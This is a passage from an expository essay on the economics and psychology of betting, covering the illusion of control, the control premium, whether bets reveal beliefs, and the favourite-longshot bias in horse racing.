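None of the differences between versions was statistically significant. In every version, the average stated chance was within two percentage points of the true chance. Participants earned nothing for accurate estimates, so some may have answered carelessly. But their choices of how many boxes to collect affected their pay, and those choices showed no illusion of control either.

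Filippin and Crosetto suggest that people may show an illusion of control in hypothetical choices but not when real money is at stake. They acknowledge one exception, a 2009 experiment by Gerlinde Fellner in which control affected investments of real money. They also describe a 2011 experiment by K. K. Li, in which people's preferences varied widely. Some paid to avoid choosing numbers, and others paid to let a coin toss decide who would choose. Even among those who chose to have control, fewer than 5 per cent thought it would improve their chance of winning, so most of them wanted control for its own sake.

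### Does choosing a ticket make it seem luckier?

In a 1995 paper quoted in the blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), Anton Kühberger and three colleagues reported that they tried four times to replicate the finding from Langer's ticket experiment and a related one, and failed each time.

Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, 399 people each received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number from 1 to 6, which paid six times the bet if it won. People bet 21 cents on average whether they or the computer chose the number.

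People did bet more when choosing gave them real control. In another experiment, some participants saw six numbers whose chances of winning ranged from 10 to 60 per cent. Those who could choose their number bet 25 cents on average, compared with 20 cents for those who couldn't. When every number had a 35 per cent chance, both groups bet 18 cents.

In a few experiments, people who chose for themselves did state a higher chance of winning. In one, participants saw three identical boxes, one of which contained $1. Those who chose a box gave it a 35.6 per cent chance of containing the money, while those who were assigned a box by the computer gave it a 32.1 per cent chance. This gap can arise even if choosing a box doesn't change anyone's belief about where the money is, although it looks like an illusion of control.

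Suppose a quarter of people think one box is lucky and has a 50 per cent chance, and everyone else thinks all three are equally likely. If people can choose, those with a lucky box will pick it, so the average stated chance is

3/4 × 33.3 + 1/4 × 50 = 37.5 per cent.

If the computer assigns the boxes, only a third of the superstitious people get their lucky one, and the average is 33.3 per cent.

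Klusowski and colleagues asked some participants for their estimates before they had a box, to distinguish the two explanations. If choosing creates an illusion, the chance people give their most favoured box should rise after they choose. In an experiment with 599 people, the average for that box was 39.9 per cent before anyone had a box, 38.4 per cent after choosing and 39.7 per cent after the computer assigned one. A second experiment also found no increase. Choosing had let some people act on a mistaken belief they already held.

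*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the second experiment with 3,064 Americans. About 22 per cent of those who chose a box, 22 per cent of those who were assigned one and 21 per cent of those who answered first thought the boxes had unequal chances. In a statistical analysis comparing the first two groups, the data were 50 times as probable if choosing had no effect as they were if it had one.

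Langer's choosers might therefore have asked for more money partly because some of them had picked cards they already thought were lucky. Their belief in lucky cards would still be a mistake about the odds, but taking away their choice would not correct it.

Clark and Wohl caution that Klusowski's participants were not selected for being gamblers and that the tasks were trivial. They note that a lottery player may choose family birthdays because those numbers already seem special. Gamblers may also respond differently to games that resemble the ones they play. *The illusion of control drives bet size and reward anticipation* describes a slot-machine experiment with 45 pathological and 45 recreational gamblers, in which manipulating the illusion of control affected how much people bet. But a feature that gives players a feeling of control may also make the game more fun, so larger bets alone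 don't show that they misjudged their chances.

Early success may produce an illusion of control more reliably than choice does. In 1975 Langer and Jane Roth found that people who won often at the start of a coin-tossing task had more confidence in their ability to predict the outcome than people whose wins came later. Eben and colleagues (2023) replicated this online in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, but the effect was smaller than expected, according to FORRT's replication record, *Heads I win, tails it's chance*.

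*Examining the Illusion of Control via Outcome Sequences* extended the test to an online slot machine. In the first of two experiments, players who won early reported more control than those who won late, and players who reported more control bet more. In the second, where wins varied in size, early winners did not report more control overall, and reported control was no longer linked to bet size.

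### Giving up money to bet on oneself

Charness and Gneezy did not ask students what they believed, so the two students who paid to roll the die may have done so for fun or because they thought it would help. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) measured beliefs separately. Participants estimated how likely they were to answer a quiz question correctly and how likely a partner was to answer a different one. They then chose whether to bet on themselves or on the partner.

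Both bets paid $20 for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, so a person who cares only about money should bet on the answer she thinks is more likely to be correct, whatever her risk preferences. Someone who gives herself a 50 per cent chance of being correct and her partner 55 per cent, but bets on herself anyway, gives up $1 in expected winnings.

Participants also had a reason to state their beliefs honestly. In the 2012 draft of the paper, Owens and colleagues explain that a computer compared a participant's estimate with a randomly drawn probability. If her estimate was higher, she won $20 if she answered correctly. If it was lower, she got a lottery ticket with the drawn probability of winning $20. Someone who overstated her chances might miss a lottery she thought was a better bet.

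Participants bet on themselves 64.9 per cent of the time. Given their stated beliefs, they would have done so 56.4 per cent of the time if they had wanted only to maximise their expected earnings. With accurate beliefs and no preference for control, they would have done so half the time, so overconfidence explains some of the excess but not all of it. On average, participants were willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of their expected earnings from the bet to keep control.

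The larger figure in the draft, 64.9 per cent, should be treated with caution because it comes from 22 participants who made bets but never stated any probabilities, and their beliefs may have differed from those of the other participants. The 86 participants who did state their beliefs saw their own estimates beside each choice. They bet on themselves 59.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 56.3 per cent that their beliefs implied. Owens and colleagues think that seeing their estimates discouraged people from giving up money for control.

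The preference also varied from person to person. By the draft's more cautious method, 18 of the 69 participants who made consistent choices gave up expected earnings to bet on themselves, 6 gave up earnings to bet on their partners, and 45 did neither.

Some participants may have bet on themselves because they knew more about their own abilities than about their partner's. To test this, the researchers gave one group extra information, including the partner's score on an earlier quiz. That group bet on themselves 59.7 per cent of the time, almost exactly the 59.3 per cent that their beliefs implied. This suggests part of the premium reflects a dislike of unknown odds. But a few people who repeatedly favoured their partners strongly influenced this result, and the average premium per person did not fall.

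*Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* points out that when bets are used to measure beliefs, people who like betting on themselves may overstate their chances. In the quiz experiment, a higher estimate made it more likely that a participant's payment would depend on her own answer. Some of the apparent overconfidence may therefore have been a liking for control, in which case the true premium was larger than the measured one.

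### When gamblers have some real control

The quiz participants were right to think that they could influence the result, because their knowledge mattered. Clark and Wohl make the same point about poker, blackjack and sports betting. Players often overestimate their skill at these games, and therefore how much control they have, but they do have some control.

Suppose a bettor risks $1.10 to win $1. She breaks even if she wins 52.4 per cent of her bets. If she picks winners 51 per cent of the time, she has some skill, since a coin toss would be right half the time, but she loses about 3 cents per bet. If she thinks she is right 54 per cent of the time, she expects to gain about 3 cents per bet. This error of three percentage points is enough to explain why she bets, even if she neither likes risk nor enjoys betting.

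Custom sports bets give bettors more room for this kind of error. A bettor might combine predictions about the score, a player's performance and the number of corners in a football match. Her choices do change her chance of winning, and the bookmaker's price changes with them. Suppose she makes three independent predictions, each with a 50 per cent chance of being right, but thinks each has a 55 per cent chance. She then puts her chance of winning the whole bet at 16.6 per cent when it is 12.5 per cent, so overestimating each prediction by 10 per cent leads her to overestimate the combination by 33 per cent. Monson and colleagues warn that their results for identical boxes may not apply to sports betting, where the options have different odds.

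A bettor may also prefer to bet on something she knows about even if she judges her chances correctly. The psychologists Chip Heath and Amos Tversky tested this in 1991. Participants answered general-knowledge questions and said how confident they were in each answer. They then chose between betting on an answer and betting on a random event whose probability matched their confidence. Someone who was 70 per cent sure, for example, could bet on her answer or on a draw with a 70 per cent chance of winning.

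Charness and Gneezy report that people preferred to bet on their own judgement when they felt knowledgeable and on chance when they did not. Since the payoffs and stated probabilities were the same, Heath and Tversky argued that feeling competent itself made a bet attractive. *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty* instead proposes that people like to bet on any task they could learn to do better, whether or not they have learned it. Its experiments supported this view across a range of competence.

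A football fan could therefore prefer a bet on a match to an equally promising bet on roulette without overestimating her skill. A preference for familiar subjects may also partly explain why the Tanzanian bettors described earlier valued sports bets more than draws from an urn.

Some slot machines have a button that stops the reels, but it gives players no control over the result, which the machine has already determined. Games of pure chance can still offer real choices. For example, many slot machines let players bet on several lines at once. Clark and Wohl explain that playing more lines produces small wins more often but does not change the average return. Someone who plays many lines may think it makes the machine more profitable, or may just prefer frequent small wins.

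### What questionnaires about control can show

Psychologists also measure the illusion of control with questionnaires in which gamblers rate their agreement with statements about luck, skill and influence over results. Clark and Wohl report that people with gambling problems consistently score higher on these questionnaires. They trace the questionnaires to earlier studies in which gamblers said their thoughts aloud as they played, and most of those thoughts were mistaken.

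These findings show that illusory beliefs and gambling problems often occur together, but not which causes which. A false sense of control may lead someone to gamble too much. Someone who already gambles too much may also adopt the belief to justify the gambling, or acquire it from memorable wins. A general tendency towards superstition could contribute to both.

Monson and colleagues compared gamblers with people who had not gambled in the past year. The odds of giving the three boxes unequal chances were about a third lower among gamblers with no symptoms of problem gambling and 78 per cent higher among high-risk gamblers. If false beliefs about chance were the main reason people gamble at all, gamblers without symptoms should have been at least as likely as non-gamblers to hold them. But such beliefs could still help explain why some people gamble too much.

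Questionnaire scores also can't show whether a belief is strong enough to explain a bet. A player who strongly agrees that she has a special skill at roulette might think black has a 48 per cent chance or a 60 per cent chance, and only the second belief would make an even-money bet look profitable. She may also agree with a statement about control because she likes feeling in control.

Changing people's beliefs and then observing their behavior provides better evidence about cause. Clark and Wohl describe a study by Robert Williams and Dennis Connolly, who taught university students the mathematics of gambling as part of a statistics course. The students did better on a test at the end of the course but did not gamble less. They may have gambled for reasons other than false beliefs, or known the right answers in class but forgotten them when they played. Clinical trials of therapy that only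 corrects gamblers' beliefs have had mixed results.

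## What must be assumed before a bet can reveal a mistake?

A person who bets on tails at poor odds may think tails is likely, or may value money more if tails comes up. The second explanation sounds odd for a coin but is common elsewhere. For example, a football fan who expects his team to lose may still refuse to bet against it because he doesn't want to profit from its defeat. Economists call this state-dependent utility because the value of money to him depends on which event (or "state") occurs. To infer a person's beliefs from his bets, an observer must either rule this out or measure it.

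### One set of choices, many beliefs

Suppose a bet pays x(s) dollars if event s occurs. Someone with beliefs p and utility u values the bet at

Σ p(s) u(x(s)).

Now take any other beliefs q that give every event some chance, and let the utility of x dollars in event s be p(s)u(x)/q(s). Someone with these beliefs and this utility values the bet at

Σ q(s) × p(s) u(x(s)) / q(s) = Σ p(s) u(x(s)).

The q's cancel, so both people rank every possible bet in the same order. Tsakas (2023) explains in *Belief identification by proxy* that even a complete record of someone's preferences between bets could not identify their beliefs.

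For example, two risk-neutral players might see a fair coin land heads three times. One thinks the next flip has a 60 per cent chance of tails. The other knows the chance is 50 per cent, but values a dollar at 1.2 if the coin lands tails and 0.8 if it lands heads. A bet that pays $10 on tails and $5 on heads is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 to the first player and 0.5 × 1.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 8 to the second. They will also agree on the value of every other bet on that flip.

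This is consistent with Savage's theorem, which derives a single probability function from a person's ranking of all gambles, but only if a sum of money has the same utility in every event. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, calls this assumption a convention and points out that no choice between bets could refute it.

Savage's axioms do exclude some kinds of state-dependent utility. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, illustrates this with a story from the economist Robert Aumann's letter to Savage. Mr Smith's wife needs a dangerous operation, and a decision theorist tries to learn what he thinks of her chances by offering him bets. If her death would make him more cautious with money, the event he prefers to bet on could change with the size of the prize. Savage's axioms don't allow this, so the theorist could tell from Mr Smith's choices that he had violated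 them.

But his choices would satisfy all the axioms if her death halved the value of every dollar to him. If he thought she had a 50 per cent chance of surviving, he would bet like someone who thought her chance was two in three. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he would bet as though he were certain she would live. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

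One proposed solution is to ask people about hypothetical choices. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) supplement a person's actual preferences with those she would have under an imagined set of probabilities. We could ask the two coin players how they would bet if they were sure that tails had a 50 per cent chance. The first would stop favouring tails, but the second would not. However, *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that the 1983 system depends on an arbitrary choice of imagined probabilities and doesn't guarantee a unique answer. The paper adds that another system, first designed by Karni and Schmeidler, does guarantee one. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond actual choices.

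### Betting on a coin

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin take a more practical approach. They start with a weak assumption about what people want, so that bets can reveal beliefs. They then compare those beliefs with the true chances and use any mistakes they find to interpret the person's other choices. For coin flips, they assume that a person prefers more money to less, and that the value of money to her doesn't depend on how the coin lands. This is much more plausible than it was for Mr Smith, because nothing else in her life depends on the coin.

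Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, imagine someone who makes these choices about the next flip of a fair coin:

| Flips just seen | Bet she takes | Bet she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads | $85 on heads, $120 on tails | $120 on heads, $90 on tails |
| Three tails | $120 on heads, $85 on tails | $90 on heads, $120 on tails |
| None | $90 on heads, $120 on tails | $120 on heads, $85 on tails |
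| None | $120 on heads, $90 on tails | $85 on heads, $120 on tails |

After three heads, both bets give her an even chance of $120. If she doesn't win the $120, the bet she rejects pays $90 and the bet she takes pays $85. The rejected bet is therefore at least as good at every rank, because its better prize is the same and its worse prize is $5 higher.

No attitude to risk can explain this choice if she knows the odds. Anyone who wants more money would rather have an even chance of $120 or $90 than an even chance of $120 or $85, whether they like risk or dislike it. Probability weighting can't explain the choice either, because $90 is better than $85 whatever weight she gives to an even chance. A general enjoyment of gambling can't explain it, since both options are bets on the same flip.

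She must therefore think that tails is more likely than heads. If she is risk-neutral and puts the chance of tails at t, she prefers the bet she took only if

85(1 − t) + 120t > 120(1 − t) + 90t.

This requires t to be above 35/65, or about 53.8 per cent. The shape of her utility curve makes little difference. If her utility were the square root of the payoff, which would make her risk-averse, t would have to be above 54.2 per cent.

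A fixed liking for tails could not explain both of her first two choices in the table, because she bets on heads after three tails. When she has seen no flips, she takes the better bet whichever side it favours. The pattern fits the gambler's fallacy, and it is better evidence than a roulette player's choice of black over red, because that choice costs the player nothing. But the test can miss small errors, because someone who put the chance of tails at 52 per cent would still take the better bet.

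### Paying in chances of winning

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, describe a way to measure beliefs that doesn't depend on the shape of the utility curve. They vary the chance of winning a prize rather than its size. Suppose a person can choose between a bet that gives her a 45 per cent chance of winning $1 if a coin lands tails and one that gives her a 55 per cent chance of winning $1 if it lands heads. She can only end up with $1 or nothing, so if she wants the dollar, she should take the bet with the better overall chance of winning. If she bets on tails, then 0.45t > 0.55(1 − t), where t is the probability she assigns to tails, so she must put the chance of tails above 55 per cent.

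To find the exact belief, the experimenter asks her to name a cutoff, q, and then draws a number r at random between 0 and 1. If r is below q, she bets on tails and wins the dollar with probability 1 − r if tails comes up. Otherwise she bets on heads and wins it with probability r if heads comes up. Betting on tails gives her the better chance when

t(1 − r) > (1 − t)r,

which simplifies to t > r. She therefore does best by naming her true belief as the cutoff.

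Suppose she puts the chance of tails at 0.55 but names 0.65, and the number drawn is 0.60. She then bets on tails and, by her own estimate, has a 0.55 × 0.40 = 22 per cent chance of winning. If she had named 0.55, she would have bet on heads, with a 0.45 × 0.60 = 27 per cent chance of winning. The quiz experiment by Owens and colleagues gave participants a similar reason to be honest.

This method still assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands. If she knew the coin was fair but valued a dollar 1.22 times as much after tails as after heads, she would also name 0.55. The method also assumes that she correctly combines the chance of tails with the chance of the prize.

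### Recovering a preference from a mistaken choice

Once we know that someone believes in the gambler's fallacy, we can learn more from her other choices. In Kőszegi and Rabin's 2007 example, the same person also bets for fruit. After three heads, she prefers a bet that pays 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to one that pays 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. When she has seen no flips, she prefers the bets that pay 5 pieces of fruit.

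If we assumed that she knew the odds, her choice after three heads would make no sense, because she turned down an even chance of 5 apples or 5 oranges for an even chance of 4 apples or 4 oranges. But if she thinks tails is due, she gave up a piece of fruit so that tails would pay oranges. We can then infer that she likes oranges more than apples, and predict that she would pick an orange if there were no coin involved.

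We can also estimate how much more she likes oranges than apples if we know how strongly she believes in the fallacy. Suppose she puts the chance of tails at 70 per cent, and 5 oranges are worth five times as much to her as one. To justify her choice, an orange must then be worth at least 1.8 apples to her. If she put the chance of tails at 60 per cent, it would have to be worth at least 3.5 apples. An error in measuring her belief would therefore distort our estimate of her preference.

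Her bet doesn't get her more oranges. The coin is fair, so she gets 4 oranges half the time when she could have had 5 half the time. In Kőszegi and Rabin's terms, her behaviour reveals her preference but doesn't implement it.

We can recover attitudes to risk in a similar way. The 2008 chapter compares two imaginary bettors, Giles and Fiona. Giles always values a bet at the average of the square roots of its two payoffs, so he is risk-averse. Fiona does the same when she has seen no flips, but after six heads she gives tails a weight of 0.55 and heads a weight of 0.45. She would then choose a bet that pays $9 on heads and $16 on tails over one that pays $16 on heads and $10 on tails, although the second is better on a fair coin. If we assumed that she knew the odds, no utility curve that rises with money could explain her choice. Allowing for the gambler's fallacy explains it and shows that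 she is exactly as risk-averse as Giles.

This works because Fiona makes no mistake on the first flip, so her choices there directly show her attitude to risk. An observer needs a situation like this, or some other way to learn the person's beliefs.

The method can also imply that a person would be better off with options she would not choose. Suppose coin A has just landed heads three times, and the bettor in the table can choose between the two bets in its first row. She takes the one that pays $102.50 on average. With a new coin B, she could choose between a bet that pays $120 on heads and $89 on tails, and one that pays $84 on heads and $120 on tails. Each pays a dollar less on one side than the matching bet on coin A, but she would take the first, which pays $104.50 on average. She would therefore do better with coin B, yet she might pick coin A because its prizes are larger and she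 thinks it is more predictable.

### Could she just like betting on reversals?

The bettor may not be making a mistake. She may know that the coin is fair but like betting on tails after a run of heads and on heads after a run of tails, and have no favourite side when she has seen no flips. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that this explains her choices as well as a mistaken belief does.

They also accept a more general version of the objection. People may care about which options they have as well as what they end up with, and choices from one set of options can't show whether someone would have been happier with a different set. In their extreme example, a person always chooses cake over a painful death, but her choices can't rule out that she would be happiest if death were her only option. Any pattern of choices, combined with any claim about what makes someone better off, is therefore consistent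 with some model of a perfectly rational person. Computer scientists have proved a related result about algorithms that infer rewards from behaviour.

Even economists who assume that people make no mistakes must make assumptions that choices can't test. Kőszegi and Rabin defend their own assumption by arguing that it gives a simpler theory that applies to new situations. If a bettor thinks tails is due after a run of heads, we can predict that she will favour tails when she bets for money, fruit or anything else she wants. If she just likes betting money on reversals, we can't predict how she will bet for fruit, or learn from those bets which fruit she prefers.

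This is a good reply if the supposed taste applies only to money. But the sceptic could say that the gambler values every prize more when it comes with a reversal. If the increase is the same for every prize, this explanation predicts the same bets on the coin as the gambler's fallacy, for the reason given at the start of this section.

Baccelli doubts that simplicity can justify assuming that utility never depends on the event. He argues that we might accept a simple assumption that is only roughly true, but here the simple and complicated descriptions imply exactly the same preferences, so neither approximates the other.

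Other kinds of evidence can still make one explanation more plausible. In Gal and Baron's experiment, people gave answers based on the gambler's fallacy when asked how to maximise their earnings. A belief that a colour is due easily explains those answers, while a taste for betting on reversals does not. Kőszegi and Rabin welcome such evidence, including what people say they believe.

They suggest a similar test for small investors who trade so often that fees consume much of their returns. These investors may enjoy trading, or they may wrongly think they can pick better stocks. Offering them bets on whether the stocks they buy will do better than others could help show which. But the assumption about money is less likely to hold here. An investor whose savings are in the stock market will be poorer if it falls, and may then value an extra dollar more. So she might bet on a fall even if she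 thinks one is unlikely.

### Fans who won't bet against their team

Sports fans also have a stake in the events they bet on, and they often avoid bets that would compensate them for a defeat. Morewedge, Tang and Larrick (2016), in *Betting Your Favorite to Win*, offered American college sports fans a free bet that paid $5 in real money if their team lost. In two of the paper's studies, more than 45 per cent of the fans turned it down.

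Overconfidence is unlikely to explain why these fans turned down the bet. A fan who gives her team a 90 per cent chance of winning should still expect to make 50 cents from it, and she can't lose anything by accepting. Only a fan who was certain of victory would think the bet worthless. Like the coin bettor, these fans rejected the option that paid more, but their reason was probably a preference rather than a mistaken belief. An observer who assumed that money was worth as much to them after a defeat as after a win would wrongly conclude that they thought their team couldn't lose.

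Morewedge and colleagues found that neither optimism nor a general dislike of hedging (betting on an outcome to offset the harm it would do) explained fans' reluctance to bet against their own team. They think fans refuse because accepting would feel like a sign that they are not truly loyal. The Journalist's Resource's *Most people won't bet against favorite candidates, teams* reports that the researchers found no evidence for superstition or for a moral objection to profiting from suffering. Fans were willing to gamble on the suffering of the other team's supporters. Comparing the bet to insurance didn't change their minds.

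Fans were more willing to bet against their team when the reward was larger. This suggests that enough money can outweigh their reluctance to be disloyal, and that they may be reluctant to place the bet itself, whoever wins. If so, larger prizes would make a fan's bets a better guide to her beliefs. They would not help with someone like Mr Smith, for whom every dollar loses the same share of its value.

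A bet can also reflect both beliefs and loyalty to a team. *The Price of Identity* (Donkor, Götte and colleagues, 2023) examines soccer fans' bets on English Premier League matches. About 800 people in Kenya and 1,600 in the United Kingdom placed nearly 40,000 bets, according to *What soccer fans can teach us about the rationale*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR. The researchers measured fans' beliefs separately from their bets, and compared matches involving each fan's team with similar matches between teams the fan didn't support.

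Fans overestimated their own team's chances by 10 to 18 per cent, and bet about 20 per cent more of their budget on that team than on neutral teams. Using a model of how people divide money between bets, Donkor and colleagues attribute 30 to 44 per cent of the extra betting to overoptimism. They attribute the rest to a dislike of betting against the team, which has the same effect as valuing winnings from its defeat 17 to 27 per cent less.

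A discount of that size could easily be taken for a mistaken belief. Suppose a risk-neutral fan correctly gives each team a 50 per cent chance, ignoring draws, but values money won on her team's defeat 20 per cent less than money won on its victory. She will bet as though her team had a 1/1.8, or 56 per cent, chance of winning. Her bets would not change if someone tried to correct her beliefs, because they are already right. UniDistance Suisse, one researcher's university, likewise concludes from the study that correcting fans' beliefs would not be enough to remove the distortion in their bets.

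The exact split between overoptimism and loyalty depends on the model and on whether fans reported their beliefs sincerely. A fan who feels disloyal betting against her team may also feel disloyal saying that it will probably lose, in which case some of the measured overoptimism is loyalty rather than mistaken belief.

Loyalty may itself involve a mistaken belief about how a bet will feel. Kossuth, Powdthavee and colleagues (2020), in *Does it Pay to Bet on Your Favourite to Win?*, ran a small experiment with 94 England supporters during the 2018 World Cup. Before each of six matches, some participants received £3 and could keep it or bet it. They bet on England in 52.6 per cent of these decisions and on the opponent in 17.2 per cent. For the other participants, a coin flip decided which team their £3 was bet on.

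After England lost, people who had bet on England became less happy than those who had kept the money, but people who had bet on the opponent did not. After England won, betting on the opponent didn't make people measurably less happy either. Kossuth and colleagues conclude that fans overestimate how bad it will feel to bet against their team and underestimate how bad it will feel to lose both the match and the bet.

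If so, some fans would bet against their team if they could predict their feelings better. But participants whose bets were decided by a coin had no reason to feel disloyal, so their happiness is weak evidence of how bad fans would feel if they chose to bet against England. The participants who did choose to bet against England may already have been less attached to the team.

### Finding beliefs when the outcome matters

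Tsakas proposes a way to measure people's beliefs about events they care about, by having them bet on something else. In his example, an illness has paralysed a man, and an observer wants to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered and they could enjoy it together, so her bets on his recovery would be misleading. But suppose he joins a drug trial, and she knows he has an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which one he got.

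The observer can therefore offer her bets on whether he got the drug that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't. Within each set, all the money arrives in the same circumstances, so its value to her doesn't affect which side she takes.

Suppose these bets show that she would put the chance that he got the drug at 60 per cent if he recovered and at 30 per cent if he didn't. These figures must average out to the 50 per cent she started with. If r is her belief that he will recover, then

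0.6r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.5,

so r is two in three. Her belief about his chances on the placebo, which is what she would have believed without the trial, is then 0.4 × 2/3 ÷ 0.5, or 53 per cent.

The method fails if she thinks the drug makes no difference, because both figures would then be 50 per cent and any value of r would fit. It also assumes that she doesn't care about the drug for its own sake, as she might if it had side effects. Tsakas argues that this is easier to defend than assuming she doesn't care whether her husband recovers.

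For a football fan who thought one of two referees favoured her team, the side bet might be on which of them the league had picked by lot. Some of these bets would pay only if her team lost, so the prizes would have to be large enough for her to want the money.

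## Do racetrack odds show love of risk or misjudged chances?

For decades, economists have used racetrack records to estimate what the typical bettor wants or believes. The records cover millions of horses and include both the odds and the results. However, they rarely show who placed which bet, and economists cannot design the bets to reveal what someone believes, as they could in an experiment.

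At odds of 4/1, a winning $1 bet returns the stake plus $4, or $5 in all. American tracks, like the New Jersey lottery, are pari-mutuel, which means that the winners share the pool after the track has kept a fraction t. If a fraction s of the money is on the winning horse, each dollar bet on it returns (1 − t)/s. If the track keeps 20 per cent and 16 per cent of the money is on the winner, each dollar returns $5, which is odds of 4/1. Odds are therefore short on horses that many people back (favourites) and long on those that few people back (longshots).

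### How much longshots lose

Snowberg and Wolfers analysed official records of 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Bettors lost money at all odds, but they lost far more on longshots.

| Bet | Average loss per dollar |
|---|---|
| The favourite in every race | 5.5 cents |
| A horse picked at random | 23 cents |
| Horses at 100/1 or longer | 61 cents |

Bets on unlikely winners lose more per dollar than bets on likely ones, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. R. M. Griffith first reported it in 1949. Snowberg and Wolfers found it in Britain, where bookmakers set the odds, and in Australia, where bookmakers compete with a state-run pool. Two studies of races in Hong Kong are among the few exceptions.

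Snowberg and Wolfers found no statistically significant difference in the longshot bias between the last race of the day and the others, so the bias needs an explanation that applies all day. Some earlier researchers thought that bettors favoured longshots most in the last race, when most of them were behind and a big win could bring them back to even. That pattern would have resembled the loss chasing seen in the Cambridge roulette experiment.

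### Why bets on the winner cannot decide

A love of risk and misjudged chances could each explain the bias, just as each could explain the prices in the shop with many kinds of ticket. Suppose bettors know each horse's true chance of winning, p, and are just willing to back it at odds of O/1. On the earlier scale, where a lost bet has a utility of 0 and not betting has a utility of 1,

p · U(O) = 1,

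so winning at those odds must have a utility of 1/p.

Suppose instead that bettors are risk-neutral but treat a true chance of p as if it were π(p). They are just willing to bet when

π(p)(O + 1) = 1,

so they must treat the chance as 1/(O + 1).

The table applies both formulas to horses at three odds. Bets on horses between 4/1 and 9/1 lost about 18 per cent on average, and the last row uses the 61 per cent loss as if it applied at exactly 100/1.

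| Odds | True chance | Utility of winning, if bettors know the chance | Utility on a straight line | Believed chance, if bettors are risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/1 | 16.4% | 6.1 | 5 | 20% |
| 9/1 | 8.2% | 12.2 | 10 | 10% |
| 100/1 | 0.39% | 259 | 101 | 0.99% |

The utilities and the beliefs both fit the returns exactly, so the two explanations are observationally equivalent for these data.

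Assuming a simple shape for each curve doesn't settle the matter either. Snowberg and Wolfers found that an exponential utility curve fitted the win bets reasonably well, but a one-parameter weighting function proposed by Drazen Prelec also fitted closely. With the parameter they estimated, Prelec's function turns a 1 per cent chance into 1.6 per cent and a 50 per cent chance into 49 per cent. Both distortions are small, but the first is enough to make a very poor bet look fair.

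### Betting on first and second place

Tracks also sell an exacta, a bet on which horses will finish first and second, in that order. Snowberg and Wolfers took the utility curve and the misjudged chances that each fitted the odds on win bets, and tested which better predicted the odds on exactas. Because the win bets had already fixed both, neither explanation could be adjusted to fit the exacta odds.

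Call the horses A and B. A risk lover who knows the odds multiplies the chance that A wins by the chance that B comes second if A does. She is just willing to take exacta odds of E/1 when that combined chance times U(E) equals 1. Since each chance is 1 divided by a utility,

U(E) = U(O<sub>A</sub>) × U(O<sub>B|A</sub>),

where O<sub>B|A</sub> stands for the odds on B to come second, given that A wins.

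The risk-neutral bettor who misjudges chances judges A's chance of winning, then B's chance of coming second, and multiplies the two judgements. She is willing to bet when

E + 1 = (O<sub>A</sub> + 1)(O<sub>B|A</sub> + 1).

Suppose horse A is 4/1 to win and horse B is 9/1 to come second if A wins. The mistaken bettor reads these odds as chances of 1/5 and 1/10, so she puts the exacta's chance at 1/50 and wants odds of 49/1.

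To work out the risk lover's odds, we need a particular utility curve. Snowberg and Wolfers's exponential curve has a coefficient of 0.017, which gives

U(O) = (e<sup>0.017(O + 1)</sup> − 1) / (e<sup>0.017</sup> − 1).

Winning at 4/1 then has a utility of 5.17 and winning at 9/1 has a utility of 10.81. Their product is 55.9, which is the utility of winning at about 38.5/1. The risk lover knows that the exacta wins once in 56 tries, so fair odds would be about 55/1, but she accepts 38.5/1 because she likes longshots.

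The two predictions differ because an exacta is a longshot made up of two more likely events. A risk lover pays extra for the long odds of the whole bet, whereas a bettor who misjudges chances makes only the smaller errors that come from judging each event separately.

Tracks don't publish odds on one horse coming second if another wins, so Snowberg and Wolfers had to estimate them. They first used a formula that treats the contest for second place as a new race among the remaining horses. If bettors treat horse A's chance of winning as 1/5 and horse B's as 1/10, they treat B's chance of coming second to A as 1/10 ÷ 4/5, or 1/8. The exacta should then pay 5 × 8 − 1, or 39/1.

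The next table applies this method to two horses with odds of 4/1 and 9/1 to win. The last row shows a quinella, a bet that two horses will finish first and second in either order. Snowberg and Wolfers slightly adjusted the actual averages to leave out the track's take.

| Bet | Predicted by misjudged chances | Predicted by the exponential curve | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/1 horse first, 9/1 horse second | 39/1 | 33/1 | 39/1 |
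| 9/1 horse first, 4/1 horse second | 44/1 | 36/1 | 44/1 |
| Either order | 20/1 | 19/1 | 20/1 |

The misjudged-chances explanation fit this pair almost perfectly, but neither explanation fit as well across all races. The full comparison used the utility curve that fit the win bets exactly instead of the exponential approximation. It also included trifectas, which are bets on the first three horses in order. The errors below are averages, expressed as percentages of the actual price of a claim that pays $1 if the bet wins.

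| Bet | Number of bets | Error with risk love | Error with misjudged chances | How often misjudged chances came closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

The formula for second place could be wrong, because a strong favourite that fails to win may have been injured, in which case it probably won't come second either. Snowberg and Wolfers therefore repeated the comparison using how often horses at various odds had actually come second or third. The misjudged-chances explanation still came closer for 57.1 per cent of exactas and 69.6 per cent of trifectas, but for only 51.3 per cent of quinellas.

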